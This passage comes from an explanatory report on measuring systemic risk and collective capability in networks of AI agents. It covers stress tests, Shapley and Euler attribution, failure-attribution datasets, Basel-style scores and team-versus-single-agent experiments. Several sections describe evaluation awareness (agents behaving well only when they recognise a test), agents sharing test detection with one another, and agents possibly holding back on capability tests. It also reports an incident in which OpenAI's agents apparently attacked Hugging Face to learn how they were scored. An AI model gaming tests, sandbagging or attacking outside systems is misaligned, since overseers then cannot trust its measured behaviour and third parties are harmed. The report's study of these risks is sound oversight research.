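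For agents, Nagaraj and Lee propose seven indicators: how common attacks are, how concentrated the network is on shared models and tools, how long agents work without review, how much they can reach, how long ago someone last validated them, how much harm the controls can contain, and how freely agents can message one another. An analyst would use records of past incidents to regress total harm on these indicators.

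Their consistency theorem states when the two routes agree. Let *R* be the bottom-up risk and *x* the indicators. The best prediction of *R* from *x* is its average value given *x*, and the variation in *R* then splits into two parts:

variance of *R* = variance that *x* explains + variance that remains.

The two estimates match exactly only if no variance in *R* is left unexplained. Analysts usually report the share of variance that is explained, called R². If the variance of *R* is 10 units and 4 remain unexplained, R² is 0.6. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a network whose risk depended on three indicators and a little random noise, and obtained an R² of 0.95. When they added a factor that affected the risk but was not among the indicators, R² fell to 0.53.

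The theorem is a standard result about variance, and it works as a warning when the detailed estimate includes a factor that the indicators leave out. Nagaraj and Lee say that a gap between the two estimates could also reveal a capability that the inventory of agents had missed. But an estimate built from that inventory would miss it too, so the two estimates could agree and both be wrong. OpenAI's agents could have had low scores for messaging in both estimates while they were exchanging thousands of messages. Analysts should also compare both estimates with the actual harm, in live operation or in a sandbox.

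A low R² has other possible causes, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. A high R² can arise by chance in a small sample. With seven useless indicators and 15 incidents, a regression would produce an R² of 0.5 on average. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend judging the model on data not used to fit it.

A hidden common shock, contagion and agents copying one another can all make total harm vary more than the indicators predict, so even a genuine gap doesn't show which factor is missing. To tell them apart, testers would have to change one possible cause at a time, for example by randomly restricting which agents may exchange messages and checking whether the gap narrows.

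### Passing the test without becoming safer

Banks can adjust their holdings to suit a stress test's scenario without reducing their risk. Suppose a test assumes that mortgages lose 10 percent of their value and business loans lose 4 percent. A bank with $100 million in each has a projected loss of $14 million. If it moves $50 million from mortgages to business loans, the projected loss falls to $11 million, even if business loans would lose far more than 4 percent in a real crisis. If every bank makes the same change, the test has created a common exposure to business loans. The Federal Reserve long withheld details of its stress-test models, partly to prevent this.

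Developers could tune AI agents to a known test in the same way, even by accident. Once a scenario is public, descriptions of it can enter the training data of later models. Agents may then handle that scenario well without getting better at similar ones.

Unlike a bank's loans, an agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which Nagaraj and Lee call evaluation awareness. If agents take a harmful action in 5 percent of real sessions but recognise 80 percent of test sessions and behave well in those, the measured rate will be 1 percent. Nagaraj and Lee offer no data on how often models recognise tests. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents may work hard to game a test, since they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

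A group of agents is more likely than a single agent to recognise a test if its members can share what they notice. If each of 100 agents independently has a 3 percent chance of spotting that a run is a test, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent, and that agent could inform the rest with a single message. Testers therefore cannot assume that a group will rarely recognise a test because individual agents rarely do. They would need to search the agents' messages for discussion of the test, and repeat some runs with communication blocked to see whether behaviour changes.

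Nagaraj and Lee recommend scenarios that the agents have not seen and conditions that closely resemble deployment. This is a reason to use undisclosed triggers, where the tester keeps secret when the test will begin and what event will start it. In a live network, the trigger would have to be harmless, such as a fake customer record that no agent has a reason to open. Such a test can show whether agents misuse data and whether anyone notices, but not how much damage a severe attack would do. The operator could also give matched tasks to the live agents and to their copies in a sandbox. If the live agents attempt forbidden actions five times as often as the copies, the sandbox results are too favourable.

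Secrecy makes it harder to hold the tester accountable. An operator that fails an undisclosed test cannot easily check whether the scenario was realistic or whether its competitors faced the same one. American banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios behind capital requirements. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish both for comment.

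A supervisor of AI agents could keep less of the test secret by publishing the harm limits, scoring method and types of scenario in advance and withholding only the date and exact trigger. It could also deposit the full scenario with an independent auditor before the test, to prove that nobody had changed it to suit the result, and publish it afterwards so that the operator could appeal. Developers and the next generation of models would then have access to each published scenario, so the supervisor would have to keep writing new ones and show that they were equally severe.

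## Attributing system-wide risk to agents, developers and operators

Stress tests and expected shortfall produce a single figure for a whole network. To act on it, an operator has to decide which agent to restrict, and a regulator has to decide which company should bear the cost. Both need attribution, which divides the system's risk among its members. Economists have several rules for attributing risk to banks, and these can produce opposite results for the same incident.

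### Three rules for dividing a total

Suppose agent A reads web pages and passes payment requests to whichever of agents B and C is free. A malicious page fools A, and the agent that receives the request sends money to a thief. The harm, which we can count as 1, can occur only if the network includes A and at least one of B and C.

The simplest rule, leave-one-out, removes one agent at a time and records how much the harm falls. Without A there is no theft, so A scores 1. If B or C is removed, the other makes the payment, so both score 0. This takes only *n* + 1 tests for *n* agents, but the scores need not add up to the total harm. If the theft needed both A and B, each would score 1, and the sum would be twice the actual harm. If either could cause it alone, both would score 0. Banks' ΔCoVaR scores don't add up to the system's risk either.

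Euler allocation applies to any risk measure that doubles when every loss doubles, as expected shortfall does. By Euler's theorem, the members' marginal contributions, weighted by size, then add up to the total. Under expected shortfall, a member's share is its MES, or average loss in the system's worst cases, multiplied by its size. No member's share exceeds its own expected shortfall, because its average loss in the system's worst cases can't be higher than in its own worst cases. The rule needs only loss records, but it assigns each loss to the member that records it. If half the stolen payments appear in B's logs and half in C's, the rule assigns 1/2 to each of them and nothing to A.

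Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Applied to harm, it gives each member a share equal to the rise in harm when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Three agents can join in six orders. The theft becomes possible when B joins in the order A, B, C, and when C joins in the order A, C, B. In the other four orders, A joins after at least one of the others and completes the chain, so A's share is 4/6.

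| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Euler allocation | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2010) use the Shapley value to divide a banking system's risk among its banks. They calculate the risk that each possible group of banks would have by itself, for example its expected shortfall, and then average the amount each bank adds to the risk of the groups it joins. The banks' shares add up exactly to the risk of the whole system.

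*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) lists four properties of the Shapley value. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and a member's share of two combined harms is the sum of its shares of each. Leave-one-out has the last three properties, but its shares may not add up to the total. This is a problem for a regulator dividing a bill, but not for an operator that only wants to know which agent to switch off.

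### Too many groups to test

Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing the harm that every possible group of members would cause, and *n* members form 2^*n* groups. Three agents form 8 groups, twenty form about a million, and fifty form about a million billion.

Analysts therefore estimate the shares from a sample of random orders. For each order, they add the agents one by one and record each rise in harm. In the example, 1,000 random orders would put A's share within about 3 percentage points of the true 67 percent, 19 times out of 20. The relative error is larger for small shares. If one of 50 agents completes the chain in 2 percent of orders, the same sample size would typically put its share between 1.1 and 2.9 percent. Those 1,000 orders would also require up to 50,000 tests, and more if the agents behave differently from one run to the next.

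Leave-one-out often gives a similar ranking with much less computation. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on teams of four to six agents built on GPT-5.4, measuring contributions to success at a task, not to harm. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the rank correlation between the rules was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers altered the agents, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50 on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same job. Removing either one changed little, just as removing B or C does in the example. Leave-one-out is therefore least reliable in networks with many copies of one agent.

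Asking a language model to predict how a team would do without one of its agents takes even less computation, but Lu and colleagues found it unreliable. In a planning test set in the game Minecraft, the models were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, usually because they predicted success where the reduced team failed.

For very large systems, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* uses a variant called the Aumann–Shapley value. It scales up every member's activity together from zero and adds up each member's effect on the total along the way. For a measure that doubles when all its inputs double, this gives the same shares as Euler allocation. The method is fast because it needs no reruns, and it took about nine milliseconds on data from one million users of the social network Bluesky. But it requires a formula that links each member's activity to the outcome, and nobody has one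 for the harm a network of AI agents causes. The Bluesky shares come from a formula applied to human users' posts, and the paper does not claim that they show causes.

Its warning about samples may still apply to agents. For one topic, the tenth of users with the most followers accounted for 24 percent of the measured activity on the whole network, but 48 percent in samples of 100 prominent users. An operator that studied only its busiest agents could similarly overstate their share.

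### The Basel score for large banks

Bank regulators set capital surcharges for the world's most important banks without these calculations. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards, scores banks on five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. A bank's score in each category is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percent.

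Suppose a bank has 3 percent of the sample's total size, 2 percent of the links, 4 percent of the services that are hard to replace, 2.5 percent of the complexity and 1 percent of the cross-border activity. The average is 2.5 percent, or 250 points. Banks with 130 points or more must hold extra capital, which is 1.5 percent of risk-weighted assets for scores between 230 and 329.

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, without considering how likely the bank is to fail. It uses figures that banks already report, so it can be calculated without share prices or data from past crises. The table lists possible indicators of the same kind for agents and for the companies that supply their models.

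| Category | Agent | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Money, records and systems it can reach | Combined reach of all agents on its models |
| Links | Number of agents that act on its messages | Number of operators that use its models |
| Difficulty of replacement | Hours needed to hand over its work | Share of customers without a tested backup |
| Complexity | Number of tools and permissions | Number of model versions in use |
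| Crossing boundaries | Number of organisations it acts for | Number of countries and industries it serves |

Regulators could not use the Basel thresholds unchanged. The highest bank surcharge starts at 530 points, but a supplier with 60 percent of the market in every category would score 6,000. The scores are also relative, so they would stay the same if every agent's reach doubled, and regulators could not use them to tell whether the whole system is becoming safer.

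### Finding the agent behind a failure

After an incident, an investigator wants to know which agent made the mistake, and researchers have tested whether AI models can identify it from the logs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they hold responsible the agent that made the earliest decisive mistake. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the dataset contains 184 logs, which human experts labelled in several rounds until they agreed.

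Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using language models to find the agent and step responsible for a failure: giving the model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly narrow the search to half of the log. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, so a regulator that used it to decide which agent to fine would have fined the wrong one in almost half of all cases. A different method was best at finding the exact step, but it was right only 14.2 percent of the time.

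*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports better step accuracy than the earlier methods it compares, but every method is still markedly worse at identifying the step that caused a failure than at identifying the agent responsible.

Attribution is difficult partly because the correct answer is often uncertain. The definition of a decisive mistake works like leave-one-out, so it fails when either of two mistakes would have caused the failure alone, because correcting only one changes nothing. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, objects that many studies look for a single cause although failures often have several that interact. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore records where human experts disagree about the cause instead of forcing them to choose one.

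In a later dataset, Who&When Pro, the cause of each failure is known because the designers inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the dataset that can reveal the faulty step without understanding the task. The audit also found that on AFTraj, a dataset that mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, because it did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. Operators that test their investigation tools on inserted errors should therefore test them on natural ones too.

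### Shapley values for simulated crises

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy, a stock market and a social network, each with 10 or 20 language-model agents. They selected runs in which a measure of system-wide risk, such as market volatility, crossed a set threshold, and used the Shapley value to divide that risk among all the agents' actions. To test a group of actions, they replayed those actions and replaced all the others with safe ones chosen by experts.

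A typical stock market run contained about 270 actions, so Tang and colleagues estimated the shares from 1,000 samples. The estimates closely matched the exact values, but this was checked with only four agents over five steps, or 20 actions.

They then deleted the actions with the highest scores and measured how far the risk fell. In the stock market with GPT-4o mini, deleting the top ten cut the risk by 60 percent. Deleting ten actions chosen by AgenTracer, a method that estimates contributions from altered replays, cut it by 22 percent, and deleting random actions cut it by 1 percent. Across all models and simulations, the Shapley value did best in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it had an advantage because the deletion test replaced actions in the same way as the score calculation. In one case, an economy run on Qwen-Plus, deleting the three actions with the highest scores raised the risk by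 32 percent.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, but many of their results are compatible with most agents contributing to the risk. They base their conclusion on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 if a single agent in a large group contributes everything. Their averages range from 0.33 to 0.61. If six of ten agents shared all the risk equally and the other four contributed none, the coefficient would be 0.4.

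Replaying recorded actions also hides the influence agents have on each other. Suppose one trader panics and sells, and nine others copy it. If the simulation replaces the first trader's sale with a safe action, the other nine still sell, because their actions are replayed as recorded. The first trader is therefore assigned no share of the harm for triggering the other sales. To measure that influence, researchers would have to let the other agents respond to the changed action, which takes far more computing.

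### Who counts as a member

All these rules require a list of members, and the choice of list can change the result more than the choice of rule. Suppose one company runs agent A, and another runs B and C, which are copies of one agent. All three use the same developer's model, and B and C pay through another company's tool. Suppose also that a better model would have ignored the malicious page and a stricter tool would have blocked the payment. The Shapley shares are then:

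| Members | A's operator | Operator of B and C | Model developer | Tool provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 2/3 | 1/3 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Two operators | 1/2 | 1/2 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Four companies | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Counting agents also lets an operator change its share by making copies. If the second company ran only B, its share would be 1/2. Adding C lowers it to 1/3, and nine interchangeable copies would lower it to 1/10, although the network would be no safer. If the harm instead needs all nine copies, for example because a thief splits a large payment into nine small ones to stay below an approval limit, the company's share would rise to 9/10.

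*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values for rewarding and penalising agents, and states that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. This holds when the duplicate joins a team that already includes the original. The Shapley value also averages over orders in which the duplicate joins first, so C gets as large a share as B.

The Owen value, one of the rules that Lu and colleagues tested, can prevent this manipulation. It first divides the total among groups of members and then divides each group's share within the group. If each operator is a group, the second company's share stays at 1/2 however many copies it runs. A regulator would have to treat companies under common ownership as one group, because otherwise an operator could put each copy in a separate company.

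When a common shock hits many agents, the choice of unit determines who is held responsible for the harm. If ten thousand agents fail because of one flawed model, leave-one-out attributes almost none of the harm to each agent and nearly all of it to the model's developer. Similarly, removing any one of the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack would probably have changed little, although OpenAI ran them all. A useful unit is therefore one that someone can change, such as a model, a permission or a shared tool.

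### What the shares are for

Bank regulators mainly use risk attribution to set capital surcharges, which make important banks less likely to fail. The Basel surcharge depends on indicators, so a bank can estimate it in advance. A charge based on Shapley shares would be harder to predict, because one operator's share can change when another adds an agent.

Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents that add to systemic risk. They argue that centralised oversight may be impossible in a large network, while prices can give each participant a reason to limit the harm it causes to others. Nagaraj and Lee make a related argument for regulation. In their model of cyberattacks, operators whose agents can infect one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far a compromise can spread.

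An invented example shows where the gap comes from. Each compromised agent causes $10,000 of harm to its operator, and a compromise that starts at one agent reaches five, each with a different operator. A control that costs $300 a year lowers the chance of a compromise starting at an agent by one percentage point. On average, it saves that agent's operator $100 a year, so the operator doesn't buy it. But it would save the five operators $500 a year in total. Charging an operator $40,000 for each compromise that starts at its agent would make the control worth buying. The charge only works if investigators can identify where a compromise began, which the experiments on failure attribution suggest is difficult.

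The right rule also depends on the purpose. To discourage harm, a charge should equal the extra harm a member causes, which leave-one-out measures. If the theft needs both A and B, charging each operator the full amount gives both a reason to prevent it. A compensation fund that must collect exactly what it pays out needs shares that add up to that amount, such as Shapley's. Leave-one-out doesn't serve either purpose well when members are interchangeable. If B and C could each replace the other, neither would pay anything, even though removing both would have stopped the theft.

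The shares also depend on which harm the regulator counts. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind each agent in a medical team. Replacing the specialist agent's model slightly reduced the team's diagnostic accuracy but improved its score for ethical reasoning more than any other replacement did. A charge based on a single measure could therefore push operators to improve one outcome while worsening another.

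### Causal shares and responsibility

A large causal share does not imply fault. In the theft, A has the largest Shapley share, but it may have been doing what its operator asked when an attacker deceived it. The second company may be more to blame if it let B and C send money just because another agent told them to. The attacker was also necessary for the theft, so counting the attacker alongside the four companies would give all five equal shares, though few people would consider the attacker and the tool provider equally responsible.

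*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates causal attribution (identifying which agent caused an outcome) from principal attribution (identifying who authorised the agent's action). It gives three reasons causal attribution can fail: the records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognise in complete records, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems. In the third case, the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. A Shapley calculation would still produce a share for each agent, and those shares could look like findings of individual fault.

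Courts and regulators also consider what each party knew, what it had promised and what it could reasonably have prevented. They don't always need causal shares that add up to one, because many legal systems let a victim claim the full loss from any one of several companies at fault. The companies then divide the cost among themselves, and causal shares could inform that division. To establish fault, a court would also need records of who gave each agent its permissions and who approved its actions.

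## Measuring collective capability rather than loss

The attribution rules divide a total that an analyst has measured, and so far that total has been harm. To apply them to ability, an evaluator would first have to measure what each group of agents can do. Let v(*S*) be what a set *S* of agents can reliably accomplish together. One workable definition is the number of tasks on a fixed list that the agents complete in at least 90 percent of attempts, within a stated budget of time and computing.

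Abilities don't add up the way losses do. If two banks each lose 10 million dollars, their combined loss is 20 million. Two agents that can each do the same ten tasks can still do only ten together, and if their tasks are all different they can do twenty, by passing each task to the right agent. They may also manage tasks that neither could do alone. Game theorists call v superadditive if

v(*S* ∪ *T*) ≥ v(*S*) + v(*T*)

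for any two groups *S* and *T* with no member in common. This reverses the inequality that expected shortfall satisfies.

However, counting tasks can hide a new ability. Suppose two agents can each do the same ten tasks, and together they can do those ten and five more. Their joint total of fifteen is less than the sum of their separate totals, twenty, so the pair fails the test of superadditivity even though five of its abilities are new. An evaluator should therefore record which tasks each group can do, and look for tasks that a group can do but no smaller group within it can.

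The result also depends on how the agents work together. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, include the pattern of interaction in their definition of collective intelligence, and point out that agents are equivalent to separate agents if they never read each other's output. Changing the program that distributes tasks can therefore raise v(*S*) without changing the agents.

### An aggregation rule for abilities

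Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, proved a result that helps to locate what a capability measure would have to change. They start with a table of losses, with one row for each firm and one column for each scenario. They then show that any systemic risk measure satisfying their conditions has two parts:

ρ(*X*) = ρ₀(Λ(*X*₁), Λ(*X*₂), …, Λ(*X*_m)).

For each scenario, the aggregation rule Λ turns the losses of all firms into a single number. The base measure ρ₀, an ordinary single-firm risk measure such as expected shortfall, then turns the numbers for all *m* scenarios into one.

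The choice of rule matters. In this invented example, a negative loss is a profit.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's loss | 10 | 2 |
| Firm B's loss | −10 | 2 |
| Rule 1: add everything | 0 | 4 |
| Rule 2: add losses only | 10 | 4 |

Scenario 2 is worse under the first rule, and scenario 1 is worse under the second. In Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk*, Moallemi argues that regulators should not use the first rule, because they cannot take one firm's profits to rescue another.

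Most of the conditions resemble those for coherent measures, including the condition that diversification does not increase risk. The new condition, preference consistency, applies when a regulator would prefer one set of losses to another if each were certain. Replacing the worse set with the better one in any scenario must not raise the measured risk, whatever happens in the other scenarios.

This condition produces the split. Chen and colleagues define Λ(*x*) as the risk of an economy in which the losses *x* occur in every scenario. If two economies have the same Λ in each scenario, preference consistency implies that each is at least as risky as the other, so their risks are equal. The measure therefore depends on the firms' losses only through Λ. The split still holds without the condition on diversification, and Hoffmann, Meyer-Brandis and Svindland later characterised the measures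 that have this form.

To measure capability, an evaluator might fill the table with the tasks each agent completes alone. If every member of a group fails alone, every entry is zero, and Λ gives the same result whether or not the group could succeed together. Chen and colleagues do include an aggregation rule for contagion, in which one firm's unpaid debts become another's losses, but an analyst must know who owes what to whom to use it. For agents, an evaluator would need to know which skills a task requires and which agents have them.

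Suppose a task requires searching, reading documents and running code, and an evaluator scores each agent from 0 to 1 on each skill. A simple rule takes the best score in the group for each skill, and then the lowest of these best scores:

Λ = min over skills (max over agents of the skill score).

An agent that scores 1 for searching and 0 for reading and coding gets a Λ of 0. Agents that can only read or only code also get 0, but all three together get 1. The rule violates the diversification condition because the group's score exceeds the sum of its members' scores. It also assumes that agents pass work to each other without mistakes.

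The base measure needs less change. An evaluator could calculate Λ under many operating conditions, such as different tools and coordinating programs, and average the most capable 5 percent of cases. If a network can do 18 tasks in the 5 percent of hours when a good coordinator is online, and 2 tasks in all other hours, its average is 2.8. Its expected shortfall is 18, which is more relevant to someone worried about misuse. The scenarios should be operating conditions rather than kinds of task, because preference consistency requires a single ranking of groups to hold across scenarios. Chemistry and programming tasks reward different skills, so no single ranking would hold for both.

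Restricting individual agents may also be more practical than supervising what a group produces. *A unified approach to systemic risk measures via acceptance sets* (Biagini et al., 2018) allows measures in which capital is added to each institution before the risks are combined. An operator could similarly look for the least burdensome set of restrictions on individual agents that keeps the group's ability below a limit. In the example, taking code execution away from the coder lowers the group's score to 0 if no other agent can run code.

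### Why past records miss a new ability

Suppose an evaluator gives these three agents 20 tasks that each require all three skills.

| Group | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Any one agent | 0 of 20 |
| Any two agents | 0 of 20 |
| All three | 20 of 20 |

The agents work separately for 50 weeks, and each record shows zero every week. An analyst who applies the financial formulas to these records gets a VaR and an MES of zero. The regression behind ΔCoVaR cannot estimate a slope because the data do not vary. In week 51, someone connects the three agents and they solve everything. A thousand weeks of zeros would have given the analyst no more information about the trio than fifty did.

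CRISK, a partial precedent from finance, estimates the effect of a future shock from the prices of existing assets. With agents, an evaluator can instead measure their skill at each separate step. Someone who tested searching, reading and coding individually could have predicted the trio's success without connecting the agents.

As with the Shapley value, there are too many possible groups to test them all. A thousand agents can form about 166 million trios, and testing each for one minute would take 316 years. If the agents belong to only ten kinds, there are 120 trios of three different kinds, so an inventory of skills would make the search manageable. The inventory would still miss any skills nobody thought to list.

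Ability is also harder to observe than loss. A bank's loss appears in its accounts whether or not anyone looks for it, whereas an agent's ability shows only when it seriously attempts a suitable task. A success proves that the group can do the task, but a failure may reflect poor instructions, too little time or an agent holding back. Test results are therefore a lower bound on v(*S*).

A strict threshold can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose each of the trio's three steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, and each of the two handovers between agents succeeds 90 percent of the time. The whole task then succeeds 76 percent of the time, below the required 90 percent, so v is zero. If a better message format raises the handovers to 99 percent, the task succeeds 92 percent of the time and v jumps to 20. Evaluators who also report the success rate would see gradual improvement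 before v changes.

### When groups beat single agents

In the most extensive controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each group had the same computing budget as a single agent. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised groups had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, while in decentralised groups all agents debated with each other. Hybrid groups combined a coordinator with some direct exchange between agents. The table shows each group's success rate relative to a single agent's.

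| Task set | Single agent's success rate | Best arrangement | Worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all task sets and arrangements, groups did 0.3 percent worse on average. The financial tasks suited groups because the work divides naturally: one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before, and groups wasted effort by having one agent look up a recipe that was instantly available and another check an inventory that all the agents could see.

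Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Their strictest test supported the finding that groups do well on the tasks where single agents do well, but not the term that represents the threshold. In a separate check on two task sets, 94 percent of cases matched the threshold. The office tasks are an exception, since single agents succeeded 62.9 percent of the time and one arrangement of agents still did better. If the pattern holds, groups help most on tasks that single agents usually fail, which are also the tasks where an evaluator would look for new abilities.

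Even the financial result does not show that groups can do something a single agent cannot, because it compares average success rates. A single agent might have solved the additional tasks on a second attempt. To show that groups have a new ability, researchers would have to find tasks that they solve but the best single agent repeatedly fails, even with the same tools and total budget.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by comparing teams with their own members. Teams of four models discussed each question for four rounds, and a majority vote decided the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five tests.

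| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who knows most | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their best member. That range compares the unaided team with the last column, where the "best member" can be a different model for every question. On four tests, the unaided teams scored within two points of the best single model overall, and on mathematics they scored well below it. When Pappu and colleagues told the team which member had the most expertise on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five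 tests. An operator would rarely have this information. With 100 questions, a score can also be off by up to about ten points either way.

The last column counts the questions that at least one member answered correctly alone. A team could exceed that figure only by solving questions that all its members had missed, and no team exceeded it on any test. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well teams use what their members know, and the results show no sign of new ability.

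One of their other tasks resembles the trio more closely. Four agents ranked candidates for student president, each holding facts about a different candidate, so they could find the best one only by combining what they knew. Their error was 66 percent above the expert baseline. When they learned who knew what, the gap fell to 17 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A group's performance may therefore depend as much on its members knowing who has which information as on the group having that information at all.

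On two survival-planning tasks and this ranking task, larger teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two to eight agents. In transcripts, agents proposed compromises between the expert's view and their own. Communication also uses up turns. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns for work that takes one agent seven, which leaves little of a fixed budget for each agent's own reasoning. Their largest groups had nine agents, so the results are weak evidence about networks of thousands. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents on software development tasks, but token use doesn't measure ability.

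Comparing a team with a single agent on equal budgets is the right way to test whether teamwork itself helps. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team gained only 1.5 percentage points over a single agent, a difference well within chance. Even when the team received two to three times the computing, the two tied at 73.9 percent. To assess danger, though, an evaluator also needs to know what a network can do with all its resources, because each company's agents bring their own budget.

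*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and dependent on the task. It also suggests that a team might gain an ability one agent lacks by dividing up material too large for a single agent to process at once. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that AI teams' ideas were rated on average 1.5 standard deviations above those of human teams, but this result doesn't show whether one model could have produced equally creative ideas.

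### Recognising patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues expect that there might be no clear moment when a network becomes generally intelligent. A group that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone would meet their criterion only if those tasks spanned enough cognitive domains to count as general. They suggest three ways to monitor networks for the emergence of general intelligence.

| What to monitor | Closest evidence so far | What is missing |
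|---|---|---|
| The hardest tasks that the most capable groups can solve | Tests of small groups by Kim, Gu and colleagues and by Pappu and colleagues | Repeated tests of the best groups in an open network |
| How often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability | None of these experiments measures it | A running record of who worked together and what they achieved |
| Stable subnetworks whose members exchange a lot of information | Analysis of replies on the platform MoltBook by Li and colleagues | A search for lasting groups |

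MoltBook is a social platform on which more than two million AI agents post and comment. Li and colleagues used disguised test agents to post tasks with known answers there. The hardest tasks included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, others required agents to combine information from several posts, and the easiest was to continue a simple count. The platform's agents did far worse on the hard questions than individual frontier models. They often failed even to count together, mainly because most posts received no reply. When agents did respond to tasks with information spread across posts, they often combined it correctly.

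This shows what the agents did when nothing obliged them to help, which may be much less than what they could do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, had similar goals and were coordinating within days. A platform with millions of agents can therefore have little collective ability, while a smaller group with a common purpose may organise quickly. Evaluators should count the exchanges that lead to joint work, since the number of agents is a weak indicator of what they can do together.

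An operator can watch for dense subnetworks without setting any tasks. But agents may exchange many messages because they are stuck in a loop or spreading an error. A dense subnetwork is therefore a reason to run a capability test, which would show whether the group had gained an ability.

The breadth requirement is also unsettled. The trio's 20 tasks all concern one kind of work, so solving them would not suggest general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a cognitive framework for measuring how capable and general AI systems are. An evaluator could apply its categories to both the best group of agents and the best single agent, and compare the two profiles over time. Tomašev and colleagues likewise recommend tracking how fast collective ability grows.

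### Methods that carry over

Leave-one-out comparison can measure what an agent adds to a network's abilities as well as to its harms. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests judging an extra agent by its marginal effect on performance relative to cost. In a safety assessment, the same comparison would identify an agent whose skill completes a dangerous combination. It could miss agents that are interchangeable, so an evaluator should also remove all agents with the same skill at once.

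Stress tests carry over to networks of AI agents if testers look for capabilities rather than losses. They would give the network a better coordinator, more time, a missing tool or a list of which agent knows what, instead of overloading it, and see whether it can then do something prohibited. One such change can make the difference between scoring 28 and 36 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. Testers would need to work in a sandbox, because if a test succeeds, the network they are running has the dangerous ability.

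A map of links is also useful for measuring capability. An evaluator would use it to find links between agents with complementary skills, including links that carry few messages. To study contagion, the evaluator would look instead for links that carry errors to many agents.

### Where danger and capability pull apart

Cutting links usually lowers both contagion and capability, but how much each falls depends on which links an operator cuts. Suppose a network contains four searchers, four readers and four coders, and a task needs one of each.

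| Arrangement | Links | Most agents one compromise can reach | Can still do the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 66 | 12 | Yes |
| Four groups, one agent of each kind | 12 | 3 | Yes |
| Three groups, one for each kind | 18 | 4 | No |

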